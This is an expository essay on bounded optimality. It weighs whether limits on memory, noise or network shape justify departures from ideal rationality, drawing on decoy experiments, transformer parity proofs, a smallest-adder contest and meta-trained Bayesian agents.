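The most obvious bias is giving too much weight to first impressions. A three-state agent that starts in the middle moves to an end state on the first flip and may then ignore a long run of contrary flips. It gives too much weight to early evidence over short sequences, and to recent evidence over long ones because it has forgotten everything else.

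The agent is also overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. Because it doesn't know how long it has been watching, the best probability it can attach to an end state is 84.5%. That is too high after a single head, when the correct probability is 70%, and too low after 100 flips with 70 heads, when the correct probability is nearly 100%.

Two agents with limited memory can also polarize, each becoming more convinced of its initial belief after seeing the same evidence. For example, two agents with four memory states each might start in states 2 and 3, and both see a tails followed by two heads. The agent in state 2 drops to state 1 and will probably stay there, ignoring the heads. The agent in state 3 drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read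 the same studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups became surer of their original view.

The comparison shows that a good program can polarize, but it doesn't show that those readers had one. Nobody measured how many memory states they had available for the question, and they read a few studies rather than a long sequence of signals. If they could have remembered the evidence against their view and weighed it properly, limited memory doesn't justify their polarization.

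Wilson also checked whether such an agent, knowing its program and its current state, would ever see a better move than the one the program prescribes. In this problem it never does, so it has reason to follow the best program at each step. This result depends on the constant chance of ending, which makes every period look the same to the agent. With a known final date, an agent might be able to infer from its memory state that the end was near and have a reason to deviate. The version that Wilson published in 2014 treats the optimal program as an equilibrium of a game in which a different player runs each memory state.

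### When an irrelevant option is informative

Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B and can't compute the value of either. As far as it knows, each value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the two options have the same expected value.

Suppose the agent also has a third option, D, whose value comes from the same distribution. The agent can't compute that value either, but it can see that A is better than D. For example, A and D might be flats in the same building, with A larger and cheaper. Since A is better than D, it is probably better than average. The larger of two independent standard normal draws has an expected value of 1/√π, or 0.56, so A is now worth 0.56 in expectation, while B is still worth 0. Adding D breaks the tie between A and B, although the agent would never choose D.

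The same effect can reverse a strict preference. If the agent had reason to think B slightly better, with an expected value of 0.3, it would choose B when only A and B were available, but A when D was also available.

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a normal distribution. Three values drawn from the same distribution can fall in six equally likely orders. A beats D in three of them (A-B-D, A-D-B and B-A-D), and in two of those A also beats B. So learning that A beats D raises the probability that A beats B from 1/2 to 2/3.

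In economics, independence from irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option never change the preference between two others. A perfectly rational agent would satisfy this condition here, because it would work out the values of A, B and D and pick the best, averaging 0.85. The limited agent that chooses A averages 0.56. If it obeyed the condition by ignoring D and tossing a coin between A and B, it would average half that, 0.28.

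The agent's utility function stays the same throughout this example, and D gives the agent information about where to find what it wants. This departure is therefore milder than a real inconsistency in preferences, although an observer who records only the choices can't tell the two apart.

### Decoys in the laboratory

People respond to such options, which psychologists call decoys. In the first well-known experiment, Huber, Payne and Puto asked 93 people to choose between products in categories such as cars and beer, then asked them to choose again two weeks later with a decoy added. The option that was better than the decoy in every respect gained nine percentage points in its share of choices.

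Wedell later tested the effect with gambles. In one problem, people chose among an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15, and a third gamble, the decoy. The first two are worth about $10 each on average. In one version the decoy was a 78% chance of $10, which has a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than the 83% gamble. In another it was a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the 67% gamble in the same two ways. About 20% of choices changed with the decoy, with the person picking the gamble that beat it in each version.

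To explain these results, Howes and colleagues built a model with two imperfect sources of information. One is a calculation of each gamble's expected value, which contains random error. The other is a set of simple comparisons (which gamble has the higher chance of winning, and which has the higher prize), which are occasionally wrong. The model combines these with an assumed range of gambles and picks the option with the highest expected value. Finding the right choice for every combination of observations took between one and fifty billion simulated gambles.

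The model never reverses a preference when its calculation has no error. As the error grows, the model reverses preferences more often and earns more than a version that relies on calculation alone. It reverses them less often if the comparisons become unreliable.

Wedell used four kinds of decoy. Three were closer to one gamble than to the other and produced reversals. The fourth, a control that favored neither gamble, produced none. The model reproduced this pattern with an average error of 1.2 percentage points after the researchers fitted three settings to the data. In a tougher test, they fitted the settings only to the rate at which people moved *away* from the gamble that beat the decoy. The model still produced reversals in the right three conditions and none in the fourth, but it overstated the size of the reversals.

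Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found that decoys influenced choices when one gamble was somewhat better than the other, but not when it was much better. One would expect this if a rough calculation can detect a large difference without the decoy's help.

The worst results for the model involve "phantom" decoys, which are attractive options that people see but can't choose. The model implies that a phantom should make people less likely to choose the option it beats. One study of gambles found this effect, but in a study of consumer products with 262 participants, a group of only 27 leaned clearly that way, while 79 leaned clearly the other way. Howes and colleagues suggest that at least the 27 were choosing rationally, although this does little to show that the other 235 were.

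*Learning What to Want* raises a different problem for explanations in which new options reveal information about stable values. If a decoy taught people something lasting, they shouldn't revert to their old choice when the decoy disappears, or fall for it again when it returns. But experimenters can produce the effect repeatedly. These explanations could still be right, because an agent that forgets each comparison as soon as it has chosen would behave this way. However, they would then have to assume a memory limit as well as the original limit on calculation, and would need evidence that people have it.

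Howes and colleagues conclude that preference reversals are evidence that people maximize value within their limits, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. They acknowledge that many suboptimal programs would also produce reversals, as long as they made some use of comparisons. From a reversal we can infer that the agent's program may be a good one, but not how large the training gap is.

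### Going round in circles

The decoy agent has consistent goals. An agent with cyclic preferences, which a money pump could exploit, is a harder case. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argue in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that such cycles can also come from a program that copes well with noise.

Their model compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each. On each attribute it gives full weight to the higher value and reduced weight to the lower one. They call this selective integration. Suppose three job candidates have these scores, and the lower score in each comparison counts for half:

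| | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Candidate A loses to B on intelligence and wins on the other two criteria, so A's total is 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5 and B's is 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, each by 5.5 to 4.5. Each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, although all three are equally good.

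If the only noise is in the scores themselves, throwing away information in this way is a mistake, and weighting all the scores equally is best. But it can help when noise enters at a later stage, and Tsetsos and colleagues added noise to the running totals. Suppose one candidate scores 3, 3 and 2 and another scores 2, 2 and 3. The true totals are 8 and 7. Halving the lower score in each pair makes them 7 and 5, so the gap doubles. If noise with a standard deviation of 2 then disturbs the final comparison, the chance of picking the wrong candidate falls from 31% to 16%.

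The method can also favour the worse option. A candidate with scores of 4, 2 and 2 is better than one with 1, 3 and 3, but halving the lower score on each attribute gives them totals of 6 and 6.5. Selective integration helps only because better options usually score higher on more attributes. In simulations with normally distributed scores, the degree of discounting that gave the most accurate choices was zero without late noise and rose as late noise increased. It fell back towards zero as the noise in the scores increased, because winning an attribute was then weaker evidence of which option was better.

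In the human tests, people watched two streams of bars on a screen and had to pick the one with the greater average height. In the first experiment, 28 people saw nine pairs of bars per trial, each shown for 0.4 seconds. Some trials compared two streams from a set of three with equal averages. Like the candidates above, the three formed a circle in which each stream won more of the pairs against the next. People chose the stream that won more pairs 61%, 63% and 62% of the time in the three comparisons.

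These percentages don't by themselves prove that anyone had circular preferences. Someone could rank the options A-B-C on a third of occasions, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. Each ranking is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time each. So the researchers ran another experiment in which 21 people made the same three comparisons many times. Eleven broke weak stochastic transitivity, which requires someone who usually picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C at least half the time. Only three broke the triangle inequality, a stricter test for cycles because a person with shifting but consistent rankings would always satisfy it. Tsetsos and colleagues say that this test misses real cycles when choices are noisy. They may be right, but the other eight people's choices could also come from shifting rankings. *Recasting a biologically motivated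 computational model* later showed that one can interpret selective integration within a random utility framework, in which an option's utility varies from one choice to the next.

If people discount for the reason the model gives, those with more late noise should discount more. Across four experiments they did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. The researchers estimated both quantities from the same choices, which could create a correlation by accident, but the same method gave a correlation of only 0.03 on simulated people with no such link. The estimation method therefore doesn't explain the result, but it remains open whether people discounted by the *right* amount for their noise, as bounded optimality requires.

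The argument that the discounting is optimal also depends on what else a brain could do. Making all the signals stronger would reduce the effect of the late noise without losing information. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge this option but rule it out because neurons have limited energy and computation. If they are wrong about those limits, selective integration is not the best program available, and the cycles count as part of the training gap.

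### When the license runs out

The same behavior can be the best a machine can do or an error, depending on the machine's resources. If the coin-watching agent has five memory states instead of three but keeps the same program, it is still wrong 16.7% of the time with γ at 0.1. A good program for the larger memory can get close to 3.3%, so most of the agent's errors are now failures of design.

A good five-state agent is also stubborn in its end states, but it becomes stubborn only when the odds in favor of its guess are about 30 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 for the three-state agent. We should therefore judge a stubborn agent by how much evidence it took to make it stubborn. An agent with room for a million counts should not settle on an answer after the first flip.

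Likewise, a decoy should not sway an agent that has calculated the values exactly, and an agent with no late noise should weight all the attributes equally. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* claims that people are blind to the noise in their own thinking and reason worse because of it. If so, this may be a fault that their limits do not excuse. The noise may be part of the machine, but failing to allow for it is part of the program, and a better program could correct that failure.

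It also helps to check that a departure from rational choice exists before justifying it by the agent's limits. Several studies had reported that people chose more accurately between two gambles when a third, unavailable gamble was more valuable. In *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, Cao and Tsetsos (2022) reanalyzed data from 144 people and found the same "effect" in matching trials where the third gamble never appeared. The more valuable third gambles had happened to accompany easier choices.

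### The charge of fitting the limits to the behavior

Russell's warning, that with enough assumptions one can make a mistake look like good design, applies to every human case above.

Howes and colleagues' treatment of time pressure shows how the problem arises. In their model, decoys become more effective with more calculation error and less effective with more comparison error. Hurrying people could plausibly increase either kind of error. When Pettibone gave people between 2 and 8 seconds to look at the options, decoys worked less well at the shorter times. Howes and colleagues matched this result by assuming that haste increases comparison error and leaves calculation error unchanged. If decoys had worked better at the shorter times, they could have assumed the opposite. They also set the calculation error at 0.5 for this study, after using 0.35 for Wedell's. They suggested that Pettibone's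 participants may have been less certain of the values, but the only evidence for this is the choices that the model was meant to explain.

This objection can be answered by measuring the limit separately, before looking at the behavior. Howes and colleagues cite research on aiming that does this. A person earns points for touching a target next to a penalty area. The experimenter records how widely the person's touches scatter, then calculates where someone with that scatter should aim to earn the most points. Nothing in the calculation can be adjusted to fit where the person actually aims, so the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

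Another way to test such an explanation is to change the limit or the environment and see whether behavior changes as predicted. In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2020) argued that the curved way people value money and probability is the best response to noisy thinking, and reported two experiments in which people adapted when the certainty of the outcomes changed. We would have no reason to expect an explanation merely fitted to the original behavior to predict that change.

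A neural network's limits are easier to establish, because an engineer can look up its size, numerical precision and computation per decision. Anyone who blames a limit for a language model's inconsistency can therefore be asked to name it and give its size. The task environment matters just as much but is harder to specify. In the gambling model, decoys help the agent because a gamble with both a larger prize and a higher chance of winning than another tends to be a good one. If larger prizes always came with exactly matching reductions in the chance of winning, every gamble would be worth the same, and the agent would learn nothing about a gamble's value by comparing it with another.

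## Small transformers: hand-written weights against trained ones

A neural network's limits are easy to look up, but someone has to decide which of them to count as part of the machine. That choice can determine whether the network is the best program available or a poor one.

### Shape or chip

In the shape reading, the machine is the network's layout, including each layer's arithmetic, and the program is the weights. In the chip reading, the machine is the processor, and the program is any code it can run in time, whether or not that code includes a network. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter is closer to the chip reading, because networks of many sizes could all be part of a program for the same machine.

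A single artificial neuron is enough to separate the readings. It receives two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and must say whether the number of ones is odd. It answers "odd" if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero and "even" otherwise. To be right on all four possible inputs, it would need weights that satisfy

$$b\le 0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b\le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is not positive, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is also above zero, which contradicts the last condition. The neuron can therefore get at most three inputs right. Suppose training produces *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and *b* = −0.5. The neuron is then wrong only when both bits are ones, so its accuracy is 75% if the four inputs are equally likely.

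| | Best program for the machine | Hardware gap | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape reading (one neuron) | 75% | 25 points | 0 |
| Chip reading (any code) | 100% | 0 | 25 points |

The total shortfall is 25 points either way. The neuron is bounded-optimal on the shape reading but fails badly on the chip reading, because almost any processor has an instruction that gives the right answer every time.

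The chip reading compares a network with every program the chip can run. Those programs include every setting of the network's weights, so a network that passes on the chip reading also passes on the shape reading. The shape reading suits questions about training, which can change only the weights, while the chip reading suits questions about the whole design, such as whether a neural network was the right choice.

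### Three kinds of error

Learning theory has a similar way of dividing up a shortfall. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, extended the usual analysis in 2007 to include the effect of stopping an optimization before it is complete. Bottou sets out the result in his lecture slides:

$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)=\big[E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)\big]+\big[E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)\big]+\big[E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)\big]$$

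Here *E* is the average error on new cases, and *f*\* is the best predictor of any kind. *F* is the family of predictors the learner can choose from, and *f*\*<sub>F</sub> is the best of them. The predictor *f*<sub>n</sub> is the member of *F* that best fits the *n* training examples, and *f̃*<sub>n</sub> is the one the learner returns.

The three brackets are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. If *F* contains every policy that a network's shape can produce, and the score is accuracy, the approximation error is the hardware gap and the other two add up to the training gap. The training gap cannot be negative, but the optimization error can be, because a network that fits its examples less closely than it could sometimes does better on new cases.

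Splitting the training gap this way helps a developer decide how to reduce it. More examples reduce the estimation error, while longer or better training reduces the optimization error.

There are too many possible programs to find the best one by checking them all. A network with only 57 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2<sup>1824</sup> (about 10<sup>549</sup>) possible settings, and training tries very few of them. This is why Theorem 7 could not give a value of ε for a large network.

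A better program for the same machine still puts a lower bound on the training gap. If that program is perfect, the hardware gap is zero, so the bound is exact and the whole shortfall is due to training.

### Writing the weights for parity by hand

The parity task extends the neuron's problem to longer strings of bits. A program with one bit of memory can solve it by starting at "even" and switching at every 1. On the chip reading, a network that fails at parity therefore has a large training gap.

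The shape reading needs more care when the network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer processes all the positions in a string at once. In each layer, units called attention heads first take weighted averages of the information at different positions, and then a small network processes each position separately. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that flipping one bit in a string of length *n* changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, if every step of the network responds smoothly to its input. Since a single flip always changes the parity, one could conclude that transformers cannot compute parity on long strings.

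Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that they can, by writing out the weights of a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer. Suppose the string has *k* ones. A marker occupies position 0, and *n* is the length including the marker. The network works as follows:

1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions equally. This gives *k*/*n*, the share of positions that hold a 1. The same head also obtains 1/*n*, the share taken up by the marker.
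2. At each position *i*, the small network computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\big]$$

   which is 1/*n* if *i* = *k* and zero everywhere else. The network has now flagged position *k*, whatever bit is there.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other gives more weight to even ones. Subtracting the second head's average from the first gives a positive number if the flag is at an odd position and a negative number if it is at an even one.

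The string 1011 contains three 1s, so the network flags position 3 and outputs "odd." Chiang and Cholak tested the network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes.

But the network is almost never confident. When *n* is 1,000, the probability it gives its answer exceeds one half by less than 0.0000005. This doesn't matter if the task environment rewards only correct answers. If it uses cross-entropy, which penalizes uncertainty, the network does hardly better than one that guesses at random. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position to a fixed spread, can make the answers arbitrarily confident. But implementations add a small constant to prevent division by zero, which makes Hahn's limit apply again. On very long strings, therefore, the hardware gap accounts for nearly all the shortfall in cross-entropy, but not for the shortfall in accuracy.

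Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes as the hand-written one. None learned parity, and trying many other settings made no difference. Anyone can generate unlimited strings with the right answers, so a shortage of examples can't explain the failure, which is mainly optimization error.

The trained networks had a width of 16, meaning they stored 16 numbers at each position. The hand-written network has a width of 9, but its version with layer normalization needs 18 because it stores each number alongside its negative. One of the original nine numbers marks the zeros in the string, and no later step uses it. Removing it would reduce the width from 18 to 16, so a perfect program probably also fits the trained networks' architecture, although Chiang and Cholak did not build one.

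### Why training misses these weights

One weight in the hand-written network multiplies the average *k*/*n*, and its correct value is 1. If the weight is 1.01 and the string contains 100 ones, the network flags position 101 and wrongly answers "odd." At 1.02 it flags position 102 and is right again, by accident. As the weight approaches 1 from a distance, the error rises and falls many times. Gradient descent changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the error nearby, and here that direction is not a useful guide to the correct value.

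Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that no other weights compute parity on long strings in a less fragile way. Their argument uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all strings. For 100-bit strings, the average sensitivity is 100 for parity, about 8 for whether most of the bits are ones, and 1 for whether the first bit is a one.

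Hahn and Rofin studied what happens when a tiny random change is added to all the weights of a transformer whose answers are +1 or −1. They proved that, as the strings grow longer, the average squared change in its output is at least the ratio of sensitivity to string length, minus a term that shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider. For parity, this ratio is always 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that outputs zero, midway between the two answers, for every string. The ratio for majority falls towards zero as the strings grow, so the theorem doesn't imply a similar error there.

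The averaging causes this. One bit out of *n* moves an average by only 1/*n*, so the network has to magnify very small differences for every bit to affect the output. Layer normalization can do this by dividing by a very small spread, but a slight change in the weights can increase the spread and remove most of the magnification. Weights that compute parity on long strings are therefore surrounded by weights that perform much worse.

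Transformers do learn parity through training when the strings are short and of a fixed length. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on lengths from 4 to 30 bits and discarded the runs that failed to converge. In the remaining runs, the parity solutions were more fragile for longer strings, while the fragility of solutions to less sensitive problems barely changed with length. In the 25-bit runs, the error dropped suddenly just as fragility rose. Their theorem describes the loss landscape but doesn't prove that gradient descent must fail to find a solution. It also covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas positions in language models attend only to earlier ones.

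The difficulty disappears if the transformer can write down the running parity after each bit. Each new entry then depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, and Hahn and Rofin found little fragility even at lengths of around 300. On the shape reading, this is a different machine because it uses many more steps per answer, while on the chip reading it is a better program for the same machine, as long as the answer still arrives in time.

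### The smallest adder

The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right and output its answer one digit at a time, using general-purpose code that contains no arithmetic of its own. The contest began when he gave the same prompt to two AI coding tools. Claude Code produced a trained network with 6,080 parameters (adjustable numbers), and Codex produced one with 1,644.

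Other people soon built much smaller models. In April 2026, the smallest hand-written entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry on the leaderboard had 62. Both got every test sum right.

The contest compares the smallest network known to have a perfect program (10 parameters) with the smallest on which someone has trained one (62 parameters). The difference of 52 is not a training gap, because the two networks have different shapes. The 62-parameter network has no measurable training gap, since it is perfect on the test. To measure a training gap on the 10-parameter shape, someone would have to train that shape from random weights and test it.

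*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), an entrant's own report, offers a better comparison. It describes a series of trained adders that ends with a 57-parameter network. With an earlier 75-parameter shape, only about one random starting point in ten led to a working adder. Each success is a perfect program for the same machine as the failures, so all of the failed networks' errors were part of their training gap. Retraining a shape can therefore show that a perfect program exists for it, as writing its weights by hand can.

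Zarechnev traced much of the trouble to carrying. In a sum such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry must pass through every digit, but such sums are extremely rare among random examples. His early runs included extra sums with long carries and removed them once accuracy rose. Accuracy then fell, the extra sums were restored, and the cycle repeated. When he used more of these sums and phased them out on a fixed schedule, a 74-parameter model of nearly the same shape succeeded from all three starting points he tried. Three runs are a small sample, and he reported the results himself, but the change in success rate is large.

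In his runs, a typical network got 50–70% of digits right but almost no complete sums for roughly the first 20,000 training steps. Then, somewhere between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, its accuracy on complete sums jumped to over 90% within a few thousand steps. A developer who stopped training just before the jump might have wrongly concluded that the network was too small.

Parameter counts also depend on what the contest treats as part of the machine. Its rules count a reused number only once and leave out fixed position codes. The code for *TinyAdder*, a hand-written entry with 36 parameters, counts a direct copy from one place to another as zero parameters. A designer can therefore build knowledge of addition into the wiring without raising the count. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, admits that his design may be "a bit cheating" because it suits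 this task so closely. On the shape reading, such a design makes the trained weights look more efficient because it leaves less for them to compute.

### When nobody knows the best program

People already know perfect methods for parity and addition, but not for most tasks. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, writes that bounded optimality shifts the burden of rationality to the designer, "but the burden still exists," and that designing the best agent is usually itself an intractable problem. He describes an agent that must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and learns the right answer after each one. Even if we specify the agent's computing power exactly, no learning method is clearly best across domains.

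Das still thinks bounded optimality is the right goal. He suggests using the best *known* program in practice, the one we would choose if we had to hand over our own decisions in that domain to a machine. This makes the standard usable, but also dependent on what is currently known. When Zarechnev wrote his report, he took 36 to 40 parameters as the minimum for hand-written adders, which made his 57-parameter network about 1.4 times the minimum. The same network is 5.7 times the size of the 10-parameter entry.

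Finding a better program for the same machine proves that a trained network has a training gap, but failing to find one doesn't show that the machine's limits justify a departure from ideal behavior, because a better program may still be found. Several entrants in the addition contest saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters. This was not a general limit of small transformers, since others then trained working adders with 311, 122 and 62 parameters, using new shapes as well as new training methods.

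A proof of impossibility is stronger evidence, as with the single neuron, but its assumptions have to hold for the actual machine. Hahn's result on parity assumed a smoothness that layer normalization can break, and it limited the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

### Who chooses the tasks

Das also objects that the best program depends on the problems an agent is likely to face, and that there is no obvious rule for choosing those problems. The designer's beliefs about them may be wrong.

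The effect can be large even for a very simple program. Chiang and Cholak describe a one-layer transformer that decides whether a string begins with a 1 by taking a weighted vote. The first symbol has a weight of *e*<sup>c</sup>, where *c* depends on the network's weights. Every other symbol has a weight of one, as does the marker at the start, which counts as a 0. If *c* is 3, the first symbol has a weight of about 20.1, and the network is right on every string of up to 20 symbols. But if a 1 is followed by twenty 0s, the network is wrong, because the zeros and the marker have a total weight of 21.

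This program has no training gap in a task environment of strings with at most 20 symbols. It has one if the strings can have up to 1,000 symbols, because the same network with *c* set to 7 would get all of them right. Real training leads to similar failures. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on this task with strings of 10 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing.

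They fixed the problem by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length. On the shape reading, this changes the machine, and how much the change helps also depends on the tasks. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the scaling made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. When they trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and tested on longer ones, the scaling raised a standard translation-quality score from 11.4 to 12.4.

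Das proposes judging an agent on the problems it would meet in deployment. This rules out choosing conveniently easy tests, but rare cases remain a problem. In random ten-digit addition, a carry passes through all ten digits about once in two billion sums. A network that got all of these sums wrong, and no others, would almost certainly score 100% on 10,000 random pairs, so Papailiopoulos also checks ten special cases, including the longest carries. Whether the fault matters depends on what the adder is for. If someone could choose sums to make it fail, random pairs would be the wrong task environment.

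Das adds that a general-purpose agent has to divide its resources among many tasks, so it may be bounded-optimal over all of them together without being the best program for any one. A language model that adds badly is therefore not necessarily a poor use of its weights, but anyone who offers this defense should be able to say which other tasks the model would do worse if it added better.

### Whether the search should count

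The discussion so far has ignored the resources needed to find the program. In practice, a developer has limited examples and computing time, and has to trade off the three kinds of error against each other. Rodriguez explains in *Large-scale machine learning* that reducing the optimization error may mean using a smaller family of predictors or fewer examples, which can make the other errors worse. When computing time is the limit, a developer may do best by stopping the optimization well short of the best fit.

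If the cost of finding the program counts, the standard applies to the training procedure instead of the trained network. Let 𝒜<sub>B</sub> be the set of training procedures that a developer can afford with budget *B*, and let *A*(*D*) be the program that procedure *A* produces from training data *D*. The best procedure is

$$A_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{A\in\mathcal{A}_B}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(A(D),M,\mathbf{E})\big]$$

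where the average is over the random choice of data and starting weights. This is bounded optimality again, with the training computer as the machine and the training procedure as its program.

The new standard is more lenient. If no feasible procedure finds the weights for parity on long strings, a developer whose network lacks them is not at fault. But if Zarechnev's two training schedules take about the same resources, the one that worked for a tenth of starting points fails this standard too, because a better procedure was available.

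The cost matters less the more often the program will run. Suppose extra training costs a million dollars and makes each decision worth a tenth of a cent more. The training pays for itself after a billion decisions, which is a lot for a specialized tool but not for a popular online service. For a program in heavy use, the training cost per decision is small, so the original standard is a good approximation.

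Whether a departure from ideal rationality is justified should not depend on how expensive training is. A fault that remains only because training is expensive may disappear when training becomes cheaper, even if the machine stays the same, so it should not be attributed to the machine's limits.

Russell and Subramanian noted that the learning algorithm was outside the agent in their analysis. If an agent instead learns while it works, its score already reflects the time it spends searching and the mistakes it makes along the way. They added that such an agent may never settle on one best program. If its memory is too small for a program that covers every situation it will meet, it has to prepare for the near future and rewrite itself as conditions change.

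## Networks trained on many small tasks, compared with the exact Bayesian answer

Parity and addition have one right answer for each input. In other tasks the agent has to learn as it goes, and if the task is simple enough, researchers can calculate exactly how a perfectly rational agent would learn. They can then measure how far a trained network is from perfect rationality, and sometimes show how much of the distance is due to training.

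### Training a network to learn

Suppose someone takes a coin from a bag in which every bias is equally common and flips it 20 times. Before each flip, an agent gives the probability of heads. After *h* heads in *t* flips, the ideal answer is (*h* + 1)/(*t* + 2), which is 3/5 after two heads and a tail. We get this answer by taking the mix of coins in the bag as a starting belief, or prior, and updating it with Bayes' rule after each flip. A Bayes-optimal agent updates its beliefs this way and acts to maximize its expected total score. If its prior matches the bag, it is perfectly rational in this task environment.

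Meta-training can produce such an agent without giving it the formula. In each round, the trainer draws a new coin and the network predicts 20 flips. The weights stay fixed during those flips, so the network can adapt to the coin only by changing its memory. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. After training, the weights no longer change, but the network can still adapt to a new coin because its weights now contain a procedure for learning.

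In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close this procedure comes to the ideal. They trained recurrent networks, which update an internal memory at every step, on ten prediction tasks like the coin and on four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing their average payouts. Each pull gives a reward and some information, so trying a machine that looks worse can increase the total reward.

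For the prediction tasks, the researchers measured the distance between the network's probabilities and the ideal ones at every step. For the bandit tasks, they compared the rewards earned, because several policies can tie for best. They used Gittins indices to define the ideal player. These indices give each machine a single number that includes the value of learning more about it. Choosing by index is exactly optimal when play continues forever and later rewards count for less. For 20 pulls it is only a very good approximation, so the bandit comparison is slightly less exact.

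Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task and found them "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal agent. The networks behaved differently early in training but alike by the end. In the illustrated examples, they also matched the Bayes-optimal agent for 30 steps, although they had trained on only 20. Where a network matches this agent, the hardware gap and the training gap are both close to zero.

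### Looking inside

Matching behavior doesn't show that a network works out its answers the same way the ideal agent does. For the coin, the ideal agent needs to remember only the number of heads and the number of tails. Mikulik and colleagues trained a separate small network to translate the memory states of one agent into those of the other, then checked whether the translated states produced the right outputs.

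Translating the trained network's states into the ideal agent's worked well, but translating in the other direction was less accurate. The researchers suspect that the networks store more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the ideal agent the same counts and so the same state, while a trained network may have a different state for each. The ideal agent's state then has two possible translations, and no translator can always pick the right one. The extra detail doesn't hurt performance if the network has memory to spare, so the network can still be boundedly optimal.

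In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into the ideal agent's states, probably because a large random network gives nearly every history its own state. A match between states is therefore weak evidence on its own, and less informative than a match between outputs.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without a lasting memory, which could see only the last few steps. Short windows made performance much worse. In the coin example, a network that sees only the last five flips can do no better than estimate the chance of heads as (*h* + 1)/7, where *h* is the number of heads among those five, even after a hundred flips. Bounded optimality permits the resulting departure from the exact Bayesian answer, because the network has no access to the first 95 flips.

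These tasks are small, and the researchers point out that their result holds only if the network can represent the ideal policy and training converges to it. They used ten million training steps even for 20 coin flips.

### Limiting the length of the program

Meta-training can also search for good policies under a deliberate limit. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, limited the amount of information in a network's weights. Their training procedure solves

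$$\max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big[q(W\mid\Lambda)\,\|\,p(W)\big]\le C$$

where *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*, *H* is the number of steps, and Λ describes a probability distribution *q* over the weights *W*. The KL term measures how far this distribution is from a default *p*. A weight that can stay at its default costs nothing, while one that needs a precise value costs a lot. The total approximates the length of the shortest description of the weights, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This is close to Russell and Subramanian's chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, except that here the limit can be as low as one nat.

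Binz and Schulz trained networks on two-armed bandits, limiting program length to between 1 and 10,000 nats. Up to about 100 nats, the networks mostly chose the arm with the higher average reward so far, with a lot of random error. Above that, they increasingly used a strategy similar to Thompson sampling, in which choices become more random when the player is less sure which arm is better. From about 1,000 nats, they also began to favor the arm they knew less about. Keeping track of uncertainty takes a longer program, so training under the tightest limits produces random exploration instead.

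They then compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 such bandits, making ten choices in each. The networks fitted the choices better than a mixture of the standard strategies, scoring 5,563 against 6,159 on a measure where lower is better. The networks best described 32 of the 44 people.

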